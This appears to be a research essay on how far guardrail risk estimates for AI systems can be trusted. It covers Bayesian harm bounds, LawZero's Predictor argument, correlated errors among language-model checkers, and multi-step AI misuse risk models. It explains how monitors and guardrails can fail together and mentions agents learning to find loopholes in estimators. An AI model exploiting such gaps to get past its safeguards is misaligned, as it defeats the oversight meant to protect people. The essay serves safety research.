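Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. If a system takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent accident risk just below 1 in 1,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one accident. Also, if the estimator wrongly passes 1% of unsafe actions, independently, an agent that proposes 300 unsafe actions has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

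### A bound from a cautious but plausible theory

The average of 0.0051 combines two very different risks, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a number at least as high as the risk under the true theory, whichever theory that is. They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. The committee's highest estimate is a safe upper limit, but some theories are much less plausible than others, so the method also takes plausibility into account.

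For an action x and data D, it picks the theory τ that maximizes

P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ, D),

and uses the probability of harm under that theory as the bound. In the plant, the product is about 0.0001 for the clean tank and 0.005 for the contaminated one. The method picks contamination and reports a risk of 0.5.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this number is at least the probability of harm under the true theory. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the theories are distinct and countable, and that the true theory is among them with a prior above zero. Under these assumptions, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior, so another theory can have a larger product only if it assigns a higher probability to harm.

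The theorem does not specify how much data is enough. If the tank is contaminated but the posterior for contamination is still only 1 in 10,000, the method picks the clean-tank theory and reports a risk of 1 in 10,000, when the true risk is 0.5. If the true theory is missing, more data may not help. For example, suppose a coin is fair but the only theories are that it lands heads 70% or 30% of the time. The posterior will keep swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

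Another version of the bound allows observations to depend on earlier ones, as they do when an agent's actions affect what it sees. This version ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest risk under any of the theories kept. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. For a prior of 1 in 1,000 and a δ of 5%, α must be below 1 in 20,000. A designer doesn't know which theory is true, so choosing α requires guessing the true theory's prior.

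Both proofs use the exact posterior, but a real system would have only an approximation. The bound is especially sensitive to errors about improbable theories, because computing it requires distinguishing a posterior of 1 in 20,000 from zero. Bengio and colleagues note that finding the set of theories to keep is much harder than approximating the posterior.

A known limit on the relative error would solve part of this problem. If the approximation never understates a theory's posterior by more than a factor of ten, dividing α by ten restores the guarantee but causes more refusals. If the approximation gives a theory a posterior of zero, no choice of α can restore that theory.

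They tested the bounds on a game with ten actions, in which an agent seeks high rewards but dies if a reward exceeds a limit. The guardrail rarely rejected anything when α was close to 1, so the agent often died early, and it rejected almost everything when α was close to 0. With intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average risk. The game has only 1,024 possible reward rules, few enough to calculate the posterior exactly, so the experiment did not test inference error.

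Bengio and colleagues list six open problems:

- limiting how far the bound overstates harm, since some simple theories that fit the data may treat safe actions as harmful
- estimating the posterior efficiently, perhaps with trained samplers such as GFlowNets
- finding a cautious but plausible theory quickly enough to check each action
- working with partial explanations, because a complete theory of the data would be too large
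- turning a description of harm in ordinary language into something with a probability
- correcting conservatively for errors in the learned estimator, including any loopholes that an agent learns to find.

### LawZero's argument for its Predictor

LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, proposes an AI system called the Predictor that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety argument for it. The Predictor would use a fixed dataset to estimate the posterior probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. The paper gives requirements for such a system and does not test a trained one.

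The Predictor could answer a question directly, using its neural network to output a probability. It could also average over possible explanations. A component called the Explainer would suggest relevant statements, such as "the tank is contaminated". The Predictor would then sample whether each statement is true, answer the question given those values, and average its answers over many samples.

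If the Predictor's probabilities were coherent, both methods would give the same answer on average, by the law of total probability. Averaging can help when the direct answer misses something that the Explainer suggests. But if the Explainer suggests contamination in only 1% of samples, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 samples will mention it.

A guardrail would withhold an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would increase the log-odds of harm by at least a set limit. Raising the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 increases the log-odds by 2.3, and so does raising it from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. For rare harms, the guardrail therefore depends on the ratio of two small probabilities. If both estimates are ten times too low, the errors nearly cancel. But if the approximation has dropped the hypothesis under which releasing the answer is dangerous,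 only the estimated probability of harm after release is too low, and the guardrail may let the answer through.

Many small increases can still add up to a large one, so the argument uses a separate limit for the whole deployment. It assumes that a Predictor with the exact posterior would stay within this limit. Developers would have to check that assumption for each use.

A Predictor is dangerous, in the paper's terms, if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than the deployment limit. The main theorem states that

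P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

Randomly initialized Predictors can be sorted into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the exact posterior. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

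Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. They expect R to be small because the harms they consider would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 risky messages, and the guardrail must wrongly pass all 10,000. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, only 1 Predictor in 10^20,000 makes them all. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

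If the errors aren't independent, the fraction of Predictors that are dangerous could be very different. For example, if 1% of Predictors share a flaw that causes all 10,000 errors, at least 1% are dangerous.

The paper excludes harm from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes due to lack of data or compute" and leaves the size of the error from limited computation to future work. Its guarantee is relative to the exact posterior, which may be wrong about the world.

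### Could one approximation bias many harm estimates?

A shared approximation could cause errors that are unintentional but correlated. If the Explainer rarely suggests that a supplier's parts share a defect, the Predictor might understate the risk for every machine that uses those parts. These errors would all be in the same direction, as a coordinated plan would require, even though nothing in the system aims at harm.

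Bengio and colleagues reply that approximation errors don't make training favour Predictors that steer events. They also argue that broad errors would show up as higher training loss or greater uncertainty, so a system could respond by adding safety margins and withholding answers. They require training to give significant weight to questions about harm, so a Predictor that underestimates many risks should be penalized many times. Starting the Predictor's estimates near 50% could also help, because a poorly trained Predictor would then tend to overstate rare harms.

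This reply is strongest for large errors on questions that are common in training. An error about a rare harm may barely affect the loss. With a logarithmic loss, estimating the accident risk at the plant as 0.0001 instead of 0.0051 adds 0.015 nats to the average loss on that question, as much as giving a fair coin a 58.6% chance of heads. If questions about harm have 1% of the weight in training, making the same error on all of them adds only 0.00015 nats to the overall average loss.

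Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their argument that dangerous Predictors are rare. The argument can fail if the harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, in which large changes to the answers barely affect the loss. They suggest training many Predictors independently and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would disprove the claim, but finding none would not prove it. So the argument gives reasons to doubt that training would produce deliberate steering, but it remains open whether a shared approximation could make many harm estimates too low.

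### When safeguards fail together

As with the five-part machine, multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards understates the risk that they all fail if they share a weakness. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact probability for two checks with error rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

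For error rates of 10% and 5%, multiplying gives a 0.5% chance of joint failure, but the true chance can be as high as 5%. A given correlation matters more when the individual failures are rarer. The table shows the ratio of the true chance of joint failure to the product of the individual error rates.

| Correlation | Error rates of 10% and 5% | Error rates of 0.1% and 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
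| 0.01 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 101 |
| 0.3 | 4.9 | 301 |

Language models that check one another make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 349 models on about 12,000 from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

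More accurate models agreed more often on questions they both got wrong, even if they came from different companies. When one model judged another by comparing their answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. The agreement rates exclude questions that either model got right, so they aren't enough to calculate the probability that both models fail. Mistakes in the answer keys could also make accurate models appear to share errors.

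Gorbett and colleagues directly measured how often two models fail together, using pairs drawn from 15 open models and five sets of true and false claims. Both models accepted a false claim about 13% of the time. This fell to 9% when the judgments came from probes of the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. The rate fell because the probes were more accurate, but their errors were no less correlated.

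Choosing models from different families helped little. With one type of probe, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of joint failure fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, joint failure rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A less correlated model can be a worse choice if it makes more errors. Adding more checkers may also help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which nine AI judges provided about as much independent information as two.

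A world model that tests an agent's plans can have the same problem. Wang and colleagues warn that if the agent and the model share data or internal representations, they may fail together, which makes the test less informative.

### Multiplying the steps of an attack

Estimates of AI misuse often divide an attack into steps and multiply their probabilities of success. Suppose 10% of attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of success at each of five steps, while the rest have a 30% chance. The average success rate at each step is 36%, and multiplying that rate across all five steps gives 0.6%. The true probability that an attacker completes all five is 6.1%, because those who succeed at early steps are more likely to be skilled. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists such dependencies between steps among the obstacles to estimating AI risk.

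*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack with Bayesian networks. Each network combines the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they cause. Experts estimated how these factors would change with an AI system's score on cybersecurity tests. Linking several factors to the same score captures one common cause, because a more capable system can raise them together.

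The program samples each expert's estimates for all the factors together, then combines the samples across experts. This preserves the dependence that arises when one expert is more pessimistic than another about every factor. Suppose one expert gives each of five steps a 10% chance of success and another gives each 50%. Averaging their estimates for each step and then multiplying gives a 0.24% chance that all five succeed, while multiplying each expert's estimates first and then averaging gives 1.6%. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), keeps the same experts for a whole model, because estimating one factor can help them estimate another.

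In the models, existing AI systems appeared to raise the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, and Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates on a larger scale. The simulated estimates had lower total risks and narrower ranges than the human ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

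A Bayesian network captures only the dependencies that its designers include. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says that these networks can represent attacks whose later steps depend on earlier ones, while some simpler risk models treat the factors as independent. It also says that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities for them.

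### Which responses help?

A range can be safer to use than a single number. However their failures are related, the probability that several safeguards all fail cannot exceed the failure rate of the most reliable one. For the five-part machine, this limits the joint probability to 1.9%, about three times the correct value. If 1.9% is acceptable, decision-makers don't need to know how the failures are related. Otherwise, the width of the range shows how much knowing this could change the estimate.

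A range calculated from an approximate posterior can still be too narrow, because it leaves out whatever the approximation missed. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the Predictor's estimates to allow for approximation error. For rare harms, the margin has to be relative, because an absolute margin of 0.01 would make a system with a threshold of 0.001 refuse everything.

Asking for the same probability in several ways can reveal an error if the answers disagree. In Potash's tests, the gap between direct and combined answers tended to be larger when the direct answer was less accurate. But agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right, because both may omit the same hypothesis. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar limit when they paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims,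 they must share an error. For written answers, this check revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. In the rest, at least one model accepted only the false claim, which someone who doesn't know the truth can't distinguish from a correct answer.

Using the highest of several answers protects against some underestimates but causes more refusals. If ten answers have independent errors in their log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest will typically overstate a small probability by a factor of about two.

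If designers know a common cause and can estimate how often it occurs, they can correct the joint probability by including that cause in the model. Even a rough allowance for unknown causes can change a decision. Three independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would all fail together once in a million cases. If there is also a 0.1% chance of something that defeats all three, the risk is about 1 in 1,000. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly reduce that risk, but removing the weakness would reduce it much more.

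Designers can also choose an estimator by the losses its errors cause. Among methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs from language models, the best one depended on the penalty for underestimates. In the chemical plant, suppose 1 proposal in 100 is like the valve before the inspection and the other 99 are like the valve after it. A lenient estimator that approves half of the dangerous proposals and all of the safe ones loses about 2 units per 100 proposals. A cautious one that blocks every dangerous proposal and 5% of the safe ones loses about 4, so the lenient estimator is better here. But if each dangerous proposal has a 50% chance of causing an accident, the lenient estimator loses about 250 units, while the cautious one still loses about 4.
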